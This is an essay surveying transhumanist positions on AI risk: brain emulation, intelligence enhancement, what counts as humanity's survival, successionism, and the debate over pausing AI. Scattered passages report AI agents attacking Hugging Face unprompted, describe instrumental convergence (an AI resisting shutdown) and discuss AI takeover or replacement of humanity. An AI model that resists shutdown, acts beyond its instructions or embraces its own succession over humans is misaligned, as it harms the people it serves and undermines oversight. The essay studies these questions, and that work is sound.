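That year, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed. Its wiring was mostly guesswork, based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers that was far too coarse to show individual cells. In detail, the model was much less like a human brain than the Berkeley model was like a fly's.

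Schons thinks that, if emulation first succeeds in a small animal, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists worked on the same review as Schons, so the two estimates are hardly independent. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gave a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible.

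Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, assembled from many people's data, without any individual's memories or personality. It would be valuable to neuroscientists, but it wouldn't be the trusted colleague the safety argument requires. Schons took up the subject mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, but he is now less certain that emulation will help because AI is moving so fast.

Emulation would also be expensive. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 advanced AI chips, at roughly $40,000 an hour. At human speed, an emulated researcher working 2,000 hours a year would cost $80 million a year. The chips might run the emulation at up to five times human speed, but a team of emulations could do a century of research in a few months, as is commonly imagined, only with far better hardware or a far more compact model of the brain.

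### Brain-like machines that copy nobody

Emulation research might also produce something dangerous along the way. If neuroscientists discovered how a patch of human cortex learns so much from so little experience, engineers could build a machine on the same principle without copying anybody's memories, affections or fear of hurting people. This machine would probably come before an emulation, because it requires understanding only one part of the brain well, while an emulation requires every part. It would have a brain's ability to learn, but its goals would come from whatever its makers trained it to do.

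Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap listed AI built on partial results as one of the benefits of brain emulation research. Six years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the possibility of such AI as one of the main reasons to hesitate about pursuing emulation.

A harmless example of giving an animal's wiring a new purpose appeared within days of the new fly map's release. The programmer Alex Wormuth turned the wiring into a simulation and connected it to the 1993 video game Doom. He fed the brightness and colour of each frame to the fly's visual neurons and used the activity of other cells to control moving, turning and shooting. Whenever the player took damage, he stimulated two dopamine cells so that the network might learn to avoid it. Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, used the network to steer Super Mario, who ran into walls. As IlSoftware.it points out, the programmers chose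 which cells controlled which commands.

The strength of this objection depends on whether ordinary AI research continues. AI companies have made enormous progress without copying the brain, so one more insight from neuroscience may add little. The memo's writer estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, but that estimate assumes ordinary research continues. If governments halted it, neuroscience might become the best remaining source of new designs, and emulation research intended to make good use of the halt could help to end it.

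### Smarter people to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to make human researchers smarter. They argue for this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think researchers at their present level can't tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely feels convincing, though they don't think alignment is impossible. Alchemists had the same trouble with their recipes for gold, but they could try again when they were wrong.

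Yudkowsky and Soares would rather rely on people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann to solve alignment than on AI, as many AI researchers hope to do. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. They would also be "pre-aligned", meaning they would have the same kind of brain and the same basic feelings as everybody else. They would only have to design a safe superintelligence, without becoming one.

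As a teenager, Yudkowsky assumed that cleverer beings would be more moral. The plan to enhance human researchers requires only that ordinary decency survive a moderate increase in ability. Even so, he and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They want the researchers to be visibly altruistic from the start, their abilities to increase slowly, and the institution that employs them to have well-designed incentives.

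Advocates of human enhancement say less about who would check the enhanced researchers' work. If ordinary people can't judge an AI's solution to alignment, they can't judge a superhuman colleague's either. A shared human nature is some reason to think she is honest, but it doesn't show she is right. Governments could at least test such people first on hard problems where a mistake wouldn't kill anyone, and see how often their confidence was justified.

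A more common objection is that some people with enhanced intelligence would build AI faster. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who discloses working on intelligence enhancement, takes this seriously but expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. One argument is a reversal test. Making people less intelligent surely wouldn't reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence is probably better.

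The first step is doubtful, because if AI is the main threat to humanity's survival and only very intelligent people can build it, a slightly less intelligent species might well have been safer, at least for another century.

A stronger argument is that building safe AI takes more insight than building dangerous AI. Engineers can make a dangerous AI by trial and error, but they have to get a safe superintelligence right the first time. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps reckless development. tsvibt adds that smarter AI developers would find it harder to ignore the danger, especially if most of the world's smartest people were warning them about it. That may be true, but the people who lead AI companies today are already intelligent, and several have continued to build AI while warning that it could cause extinction.

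### How large a gain, and how soon

Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure for the gain they expect. They report that biotechnology researchers see promising approaches but admit it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. The approach with the clearest published estimates is embryo selection, in which a couple undergoing IVF choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would average about 11.5 points above the couple's typical embryo, and the best of a hundred about 19. These figures require far better genetic predictions than anyone can make. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that the predictors available then would yield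 a gain of about 2.5 points.

Even the optimistic figure falls well short of what Yudkowsky and Soares want. A child who would have scored 130 would instead score about 141, a level that roughly one person in 350 reaches on the usual bell curve. If the curve held worldwide, more than 20 million people would already score that high, and they have not solved alignment.

Going much further would mean editing many genes at once, or repeating the selection over several generations of embryos in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of selection might add 65 IQ points, but clinics would first have to learn to make human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Nobody knows whether the gains would continue beyond the range of intelligence seen in humans so far.

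Methods that start with embryos also require waiting for the children to grow up. If the first enhanced children were born in 2028, they would turn 25 in 2053. The emulation memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. If it arrived in five to ten years, those children would be between three and eight years old. Enhancing adults would remove most of this delay, but no one has yet shown how to raise a healthy adult's intelligence by anywhere near the required amount.

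Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the timing. They write that enhancement "is not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032" and that it couldn't win a race against AI companies. They expect even the enhanced researchers to need years or decades, so the companies would have to stop first.

### How long AI would have to wait

Each of these proposals assumes that dangerous AI will not arrive until people have changed. Brain implants would have to become good enough before a superintelligence emerged that did not incorporate a human. Brain emulations would have to arrive before other forms of AI overtook them, or during a halt in AI development. Enhanced researchers would need a halt long enough for them to grow up and complete part of their careers.

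A halt can fail in any year, so the longer it has to last, the less likely it is to hold. The table shows the probability that a halt beginning in 2026 would last until 2048, when Schons thinks a human emulation might exist, and until 2063, when researchers born in 2028 would have had ten years to work on alignment.

| Chance each year that the halt collapses | Lasts until 2048 | Lasts until 2063 |
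|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 69% |
| 2% | 64% | 47% |
| 5% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |

Supporters of emulation could try to get it sooner by halting AI development at roughly human level and using that AI to build emulations. The 2026 memo estimates that the remaining work would still take about a year or more, since technicians would have to treat tissue with chemicals and test the method on mice. A halt that lasts a year on average but could collapse at any moment has a 37% chance of lasting the full year. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would save about a third of a month, raising that chance by less than one percentage point. The plan would also rely on an AI that people did not yet trust to build the human emulation meant to keep it safe.

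A longer halt avoids that problem, but a supporter aged 50 in 2026 would be 87 in 2063 and would need ordinary medicine or cryonics to last until the researchers finished.

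## What has to survive: living people, the human species or posthuman successors

If such a halt held and the enhanced researchers solved alignment, they would still have to decide what their superintelligence should preserve. It could protect the people alive at the time, keep the species *Homo sapiens* going, or ensure that minds of some kind continue after both are gone. Writers have called all three "human survival", but a superintelligence could achieve one and fail at another.

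### What Bostrom's definition covers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life or its potential. He doesn't mention *Homo sapiens* in the definition, so posthumans would count as survivors just as people do.

The part about potential is more demanding. If people lived in peace and good health for the next million years but never gained any abilities beyond those they have today, Bostrom would class that as a crunch. He suggests this could happen because a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and uses surveillance to stop progress, or because the technology turns out to be too difficult. In the second case, nobody does anything wrong and nobody's life gets worse, but Bostrom still lists the outcome as an existential risk alongside nuclear war.

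Someone who thinks it would be a catastrophe if humanity never became posthuman could compare humanity to a healthy child who never learns to read. The child may be happy and still have missed a great deal. But that loss falls on a particular child, whereas most posthumans of the year 3000 would be people who do not exist yet. Unless some people alive today would live to become posthuman themselves, calling the absence of posthumans a catastrophe requires the impersonal view that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone in particular.

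Bostrom considered the possibility that a desirable posthuman world is one that contains as many as possible of the people now alive, since many of them want not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. If so, even a smooth transition 80 years later would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of them would be dead unless life extension or cryonics had saved them. He left the question open. Curing ageing would reduce existential risk if the survival of living people counts, but if it doesn't, everyone now alive could die at the usual age without an existential catastrophe, as long as a desirable posthuman world followed.

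Superintelligent machines make the definition harder to apply. Bostrom's list of disasters that would end intelligent life includes a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device, but that machine would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. In a footnote, he allows that a superintelligence might count as a form of posthumanity. The event would then be what he calls a "shriek", a posthuman future that realises little of what was possible.

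If a machine killed everyone, that would be a catastrophe whatever the machine did next. But if it went on to fill the solar system with wonderful lives, Bostrom's definition would give no clear reason to call the killing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom could reply that mass murder is wrong whatever anyone calls it, and that he was defining one kind of disaster, not a complete ethics. That is fair, but engineers who aimed only to avoid existential catastrophe might then overlook the people who would be killed.

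### People, species or successors

Life-extension advocates want individual people to keep living. For them, a million peaceful years for humanity would be a failure if everyone still died at 80. Some, like de Grey, want a healthy body, while others would rather upload their minds. An essay from IEET suggests that being human is only loosely tied to the species, since Linnaeus named *Homo sapiens* for its mind, and such a mind might do better outside a human body.

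Others want the human species to continue. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress quoted in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The goal on this view is for people to still be falling in love and arguing about politics in a thousand years.

Defenders of machine succession are content for neither living people nor the human species to last. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Genes once carried almost everything that one generation passed to the next. Humans added culture, which they now store in libraries and computers but must still maintain. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argued, culture will pass directly from machine to machine and human DNA will no longer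 have a role. Like the life-extension movement, he complained that much of what a mind has painfully learned is lost at death, while the person's genes usually survive in relatives. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, quotes his prediction under the subtitle "On the project to make human beings extinct".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines through rewards), made a more compact case in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He considers succession to AI or to augmented humans inevitable, for four reasons:

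1. No government or shared outlook controls the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if the first premise is true, people may still be able to stop a particular technology. Governments that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth premise is doubtful among humans, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries, though it may hold when the gap in intelligence is much larger. Even if all four are true, they show only that machines will take over, not that they should. Sutton accepts that the outcome could be good or bad, but he encourages people to be proud of it because he sees the arrival of designed minds as one of the universe's great stages, after stars, planets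 and life.

Successionists are more radical. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, they think AIs could become morally better than people, so it would be wrong to align AIs with human values, and people should hand over the world even if humanity goes extinct. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a successionist gathering, though attending is weak evidence of agreement. "The no-human future", an essay quoted in a hostile commentary (Mind Matters, 2026), asks why people still put themselves at the centre of the universe when everyone dies and none of their values will truly survive. But if no values last, the machines' values won't either, so this is no reason to prefer machines.

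A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* defends a version of successionism that doesn't try to maximise any single quantity. The commenter's example is replacing every human with a copy of one AI model, Claude 3 Opus. The commenter wouldn't replace every forest on Earth with one ideal forest, because variety is valuable, and that seems an equally good reason not to replace every human with one model.

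The table compares the four positions. In the second outcome, people keep having children and dying at about 80. In the last outcome, nobody alive today survives the handover.

| Outcome | Bostrom's definition | Life extension | Preserving *Homo sapiens* | Machine succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | Catastrophe: intelligent life ends | Catastrophe: everyone they hoped to save is dead | Catastrophe: the species ends | Catastrophe: nobody inherits |
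| Unenhanced humans live on indefinitely | Catastrophe: they never become posthuman | Failure: everyone still dies of old age | Success: the species continues | Failure: better minds never arrive |
| People upload or merge with machines | Success, if they realise much of what is possible | Success only if the same people wake up | Loss, if nobody stays biological | Success: augmented humans can be successors |
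| AI with rich lives replaces humanity | Not necessarily a catastrophe: intelligent life continues | Catastrophe: everyone now alive is dead | Catastrophe: the species ends | Success: worthy successors inherit |

The four positions agree only about the first outcome. Bostrom's definition leads to nearly the same conclusions as machine succession, although successionists want AI to replace humanity and the definition merely doesn't rule it out. Life-extension advocates and people who want to preserve the species both have reason to oppose replacement by AI, but they disagree completely about a future in which people go on living and dying as they do now.

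Two people who say that humanity must not go extinct may agree on very little, as Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By their definition, humanity would survive even if such a superintelligence killed every member of *Homo sapiens*, though the killing would be an enormous crime. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) adds that the different meanings can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best.

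### How bad extinction would be

In the paper on superintelligence, Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the condition that follows. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or involuntary premature death, but they disagree about whether the condition makes things worse.

Torres pictures this as a graph that plots how bad a disaster is against how many people it kills. Nearly everyone agrees that the line rises until the last person dies. On an *equivalence view*, it then levels off, because extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths it involves. On a *further-loss view*, it jumps, because humanity's future is also lost. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, it falls, because a world without people is better than one with them.

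How humanity goes extinct matters more on some views than on others. Suppose a superintelligence uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person dies 120 years later. An equivalence theorist has no objection, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome this outcome. A further-loss theorist may still see a colossal tragedy, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

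If the machine instead attacks with drones and engineered germs, nearly everyone condemns the killing, though pro-extinctionists think the world would be better afterward. If it kills everyone instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists disagree about whether death harms the person who dies, and followers of Epicurus think it doesn't.

Life-extension advocates don't fit neatly into this scheme. They can agree with equivalence theorists that all the harm is done to particular people, but they regard every death from old age as premature. If people stopped having children, these advocates would mourn the eight billion who then died of old age, but no more than if births had continued.

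For further-loss theorists, machine successors could make up for some losses but not others. They could finish a scientific theory of the universe and remember the dead, who the philosopher Günther Anders thought would die a second time if humanity went extinct. On the total view, a happy machine could replace an equally happy person without loss. But Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher Torres discusses, thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and his examples include family celebrations, jokes and graceful dancing. Machines might have great pleasures of their own but no interest in any of these.

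Many pro-extinctionists think existence involves too much suffering. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. By that reasoning, nobody should create machines that can suffer either, so Benatar has no reason to welcome the machine successors Sutton favors. In a call for papers on "pro-extinctionist attitudes" in Silicon Valley, Torres names Sutton and Google co-founder Larry Page as having endorsed such attitudes or similar ones. The label fits the two men if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, but it groups people who want no more minds with people who want more and better ones.

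Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and is sceptical of predictions that AI will kill everyone. Equivalence theorists can still care a great deal about preventing such a disaster. It would kill everyone, and people who knew it was coming might suffer a despair that no ordinary catastrophe causes, because they could not take comfort in anyone outliving them.

### Whether an upload is the same person

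Moravec thought that living for centuries would lose much of its point if people spent the time listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) describes an operation that would let people take part in making those discoveries.

The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of her brain and writes a program that reproduces the tissue's signals. She can press a button to let the program stand in for that tissue. Once she is satisfied that she feels no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent and removes the tissue, then repeats the process layer by layer until her skull is empty. Her old body dies, and after a moment of darkness she opens her eyes in a new one. She never lost her train of thought during the surgery, so it is hard to say at which layer she could have died.

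The button cannot show that nothing has been lost. The program sends the rest of her brain the same signals as the tissue did, so she would report no difference either way. Bostrom's 2002 paper says that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Engineers could examine the first three by questioning the upload and watching how it behaved, but they have no agreed test for whether it is conscious.

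Copying is a harder problem because, as Moravec notes, the finished program could run on two machines. The two minds would soon have different experiences and become two people, so they can't both be the person who had the operation, and neither is a better candidate. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is that somebody continues one's memories, character and intentions, rather than identity itself.

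Someone who agrees with Parfit can accept uploading, but backups may still trouble them. Suppose an upload makes a backup on Monday and its computer is destroyed on Friday. Moravec says that restoring the backup gives "another you" without the experiences since the copy was made. But if the backup had been running in another city all week, its survival would probably be little comfort to the upload facing destruction on Friday.

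Moravec's operation destroys the brain as it goes, so it also avoids the question of whether the upload is the patient or only a copy. If a scanner could produce the same program without harming the brain, the patient and her upload would both exist. Few patients would then agree to be killed on the ground that they would live on as the upload.

Even if the uploading operation preserves the patient, she may not survive the changes that follow. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through about 83 years each month. Moravec expects it to reduce its own capacity for boredom, enlarge its memory and exchange memories with other minds. In the long run it would remember mostly other people's experiences, and life, death and identity would "lose their present meaning". Moravec welcomes this, and writes in *Mind Children* that any mind hoping for immortality must keep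 adapting from the inside. He may be right, and someone who lived 1,400 years in a biological body might also forget most of her first century. But a person who uploaded to avoid death could reasonably regard these changes as a slow way of dying.

If uploads are not the same people as the originals, a society could upload everyone and never discover that they had all died, because each upload would sound familiar to friends and say that the operation had gone well. Nobody knows how to rule this out, so the safest policy is to let people decide for themselves and to keep developing medicine for those who decline.

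### Whether machines are descendants

Moravec calls future machines "mind children", which makes replacing humanity sound like one generation giving way to the next. But the machines might kill people for their resources, which children rarely do to their parents. Parents also choose to have children, whereas a handful of companies would decide to create these machines on behalf of eight billion people.

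Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If it is a choice, calling them offspring is no evidence that they deserve to inherit the world. Kinship would be weak evidence anyway. Patel observed that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed at handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Lives can also matter without kinship, as the rich and happy lives of visitors from another star would. The value of machine successors depends on whether they have experiences and what those are like.

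Greaves and MacAskill's definition of humanity requires both descent and moral status, so anyone applying it to machines has to decide what the machines' lives are worth before saying whether humanity has survived. A machine's makers can't establish its moral status by calling it their child.

Consent is a separate problem, because even successors with excellent lives might take the world from people who never agreed to give it up. Sutton accepts that change should be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people can't refuse something nobody can stop. A person could decline to augment their own brain, but by his fourth premise they would live among beings who were steadily gaining resources and power.

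Sutton replied to such worries that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons and little over governments. That is true, but most people would want to correct this rather than treat it as a precedent. He also warned against feeling entitled to control the future because humans were here first. But a person can give up any claim to control the distant future and still object to losing her home or her life in 2040.

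People might approve of succession afterwards without having consented to it. An IEET essay describes how people come to want the world they consider most likely because it makes them feel secure, and how a later generation may judge a change a success because its own values have shifted. The essay acknowledges that those who didn't survive the change might disagree. If the only survivors were machines that were glad to exist, they would all approve of the succession, whether or not humans had consented to it.

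*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, suggests that successionism spreads for a similar reason. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and it hurts less if you believe replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. That could explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. Believing that AI will soon cure ageing could be just as comforting.

### What an aligned AI would be told to protect

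Life-extension advocates would want an AI to protect particular people and let each of them decide whether an upload counts as survival. Such an AI would need further instructions about people not yet born.

People who want to preserve *Homo sapiens* would need to ask an AI to do more than prevent extinction. Torres mentions estimates of the smallest population able to sustain the species, which range from 150 to 40,000 people. An AI could prevent extinction by keeping 40,000 people in a reserve and letting everyone else die. If it also had to keep the species as it is, it might stop people from altering themselves or their children, however much they wanted to.

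An AI that pursued the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life would need to know which futures are desirable, and Bostrom's paper leaves that question open. If the AI calculated that machines could achieve more than people with the same energy, it would have no reason to preserve people unless its makers had given it one.

Successionists object to imposing human values on AI, but they face much the same problem as AI companies trying to align AI with those values. To get successors with rich lives and good morals, somebody has to know what those are and how to give them to a machine. A machine left to develop without guidance might instead turn the solar system into a calculating device, perhaps without experiencing anything.

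Patel proposed a modest target. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents can still give their children a good education.

A rule that an AI may not kill, upload or alter anyone without their consent might attract wide support. Life-extension advocates could accept it, and so could Sutton, given what he says about voluntary change. It would allow a posthuman future but would not guarantee the survival of *Homo sapiens*. If families chose to upload one after another, the species could disappear within a few centuries with everyone's agreement, and anyone determined to preserve it would have to forbid the last few people from uploading.

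## Where the groups stand on pausing or speeding up AI

Nobody has yet built a machine that needs such a rule, and transhumanists disagree about how soon anyone should. One typology, written for effective altruists, distinguishes five attitudes to AI within the movement:

1. The risk of extinction is low or non-existent, and the benefits will be large. Ben Goertzel, who heads the transhumanist association Humanity+, takes this view.
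2. The risk is high but worth taking, because AI could pack a century of discoveries into a decade. The typology puts Dario Amodei of Anthropic here.
3. It is natural for machines to succeed humanity. The example is Larry Page.
4. Technology should advance as fast as possible. This is the creed of the effective accelerationists.
5. Developers should slow down or stop, because a catastrophe would destroy everything transhumanists hope for. The examples are Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

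Some events in 2026 do not fit this classification. Bostrom, cited for his caution, published a paper in February that a leading accelerationist praised. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, although he is cited as a gambler.

### Those who want speed

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularized the idea of the Singularity, declined to sign a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He considered the threshold too vague, expected anyone who paused to fall behind those who didn't, and did not want to delay research in fields such as medicine. He has also predicted that diligent people will reach longevity escape velocity by about the early 2030s. He was 75 at the time of the letter, so on that forecast a delay of a few years could mean he dies before that point, though he did not give this as a reason.

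Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, made the argument from lost lives more bluntly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths a blocked AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". By that standard, a laboratory that spends an extra year testing a cancer drug is also murdering patients. The argument also leaves out the deaths that haste might cause.

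Effective accelerationism, the movement closest to Andreessen's manifesto, grew out of jokes and provocations on Twitter. Its followers want humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the movement's "prophet", who posts as Beff Jezos, welcomed Bostrom's paper and said that the greatest existential risk is deceleration. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, a permanent ban on advanced technology might count as an existential catastrophe, but a ten-year delay would not unless it led to something worse.

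Giulio Prisco, the Italian futurist who wrote the Mindplex article, wants acceleration "with only a very tiny bit of caution". He believes humanity has a cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children". He says fear of dying doesn't drive him, because he thinks there may be life after death. He thinks it does drive many other accelerationists, whose only hope, as atheists, is a superintelligence that arrives in their lifetime. But fear of death can also lead people to oppose acceleration if they think superintelligence is likely to kill them. Yudkowsky, another atheist who badly wants to live, wants AI development to stop.

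The forum essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* treats an AI takeover that killed all eight billion people as an extraordinarily terrible but "localized, short-term disaster", without the moral weight of losing 10²³ future lives. AI's power to kill people alive today then has to be weighed against its power to save them. The argument works only if other beings live those future lives. If the AIs that replaced humanity had no experiences, or soon destroyed themselves, the loss would be astronomical. So people who reason this way, even if they would rather not be replaced, have to assume that the AIs would matter morally.

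### Those who want a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom's summary of their book, the ban would also cover the computing infrastructure that supports such systems and research into better algorithms. He says they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. If "almost certain" means a probability above 97%, their case doesn't depend on future generations, because even by Bostrom's crudest comparison, people alive today would be better off not launching superintelligence.

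Their organisation, MIRI, wants the halt to last until somebody has solved alignment, perhaps with the help of enhanced humans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A transhumanist who expects a safe superintelligence to cure ageing one day could support MIRI's halt but oppose this bill.

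The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also wants a pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) describes the group's plan, which is to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that America is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The group thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the plan depends on a deal.

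### Amodei on cures and catastrophe

Amodei has written at length about both the diseases AI might cure and the disasters it might cause. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained that people took him for a pessimist. He said he concentrated on the risks because they were the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. He argued that market forces would deliver AI and many of its benefits whatever he did, but that people could still change how dangerous it was.

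Amodei forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. This period would begin with the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on its own for weeks and to run as millions of copies. Amodei thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026. He kept his distance from transhumanists, writing that discussions of radical AI futures tend to feature uploaded minds and space travel, and read like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture".

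In January, Amodei (2026) turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wanted limited rules for now and thought much stronger action would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, he also considered it basically impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

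Häggström admires Amodei's openness about risk but thought Amodei had dismissed the case for pessimism too easily. Part of that case is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek resources and resist being switched off. Amodei answered that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories turn out to be wrong. Häggström replied that if laboratory experience gives Amodei grounds for expecting a better outcome, he should explain them.

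By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace anyone's ability to control it. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The July attack can't explain the whole change in his position, because in early June Anthropic had already called for AI companies to slow or suspend development, according to an AFP report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

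He opened the September essay with his continued hope for cures and his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He said he felt the urgency personally, having lost his father and survived an early-stage cancer himself. The forecast was slightly bolder than his 2024 forecast because it no longer depended on powerful AI arriving first. In July he had conceded in an interview with STAT, a medical news site, that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year.

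### How he weighs a delayed cure

Amodei wrote that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying alignment in the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

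The number of people who would die because of a delay depends on how many deaths AI could prevent. The table assumes it could prevent all of them, using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. For each delay, it shows how much the probability of catastrophe would have to fall to save as many of the eight billion people now alive as the delay would lose.

| Length of delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in catastrophe probability needed to break even |
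|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 2 years | 124 million | 1.6 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.8 percentage points |

These figures exaggerate the harm of waiting, since no machine would end all deaths on the day it launched. If Amodei is right about what a year or two of research could achieve, he can defend a delay of that length even to people who care only about those now alive. A ten-year delay is harder to defend on that basis, but someone who agrees with Lifland that a short slowdown would leave a large risk could still defend it. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how quickly researchers can make superintelligence safe.

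Amodei also wants to win back time by speeding up drug approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that governments test the most powerful AI models and block any that are too dangerous, much as aviation authorities ground unsafe aircraft. For medicines that AI helps to discover, he worried more about regulators being too slow. A drug typically spends seven or eight years getting through the American or European approval system. He suggested that agencies decide now what evidence they would need before accepting computer predictions of toxicity, or comparison groups built from existing data, in place of some trials. For ageing, he thought it particularly important to develop measurements that researchers could use instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

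If such reforms shortened drug approval by two years, patients would get a new drug on the same date even if AI arrived two years later. This is probably the best offer anyone has made to people who fear missing out on a cure because of a slowdown. It would not satisfy all of them, since a patient with three years to live would want both faster approvals and faster AI. Quick approval is also riskier for treatments meant to work over decades, because some harms take that long to appear.

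Amodei gives another reason to think that caution will help deliver cures. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes a November clip in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He adds that society will let a company build these benefits only if it trusts the company to handle the risks well. On this view, a laboratory that rushed and caused a disaster might delay the cures for everyone. Reece finds the argument compelling but suspects that too much gloom will leave people trusting no AI company.

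### Fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He rejects the idea that AI is a throw of cosmic dice with fixed odds, and says the right choices can make the risks "very small".

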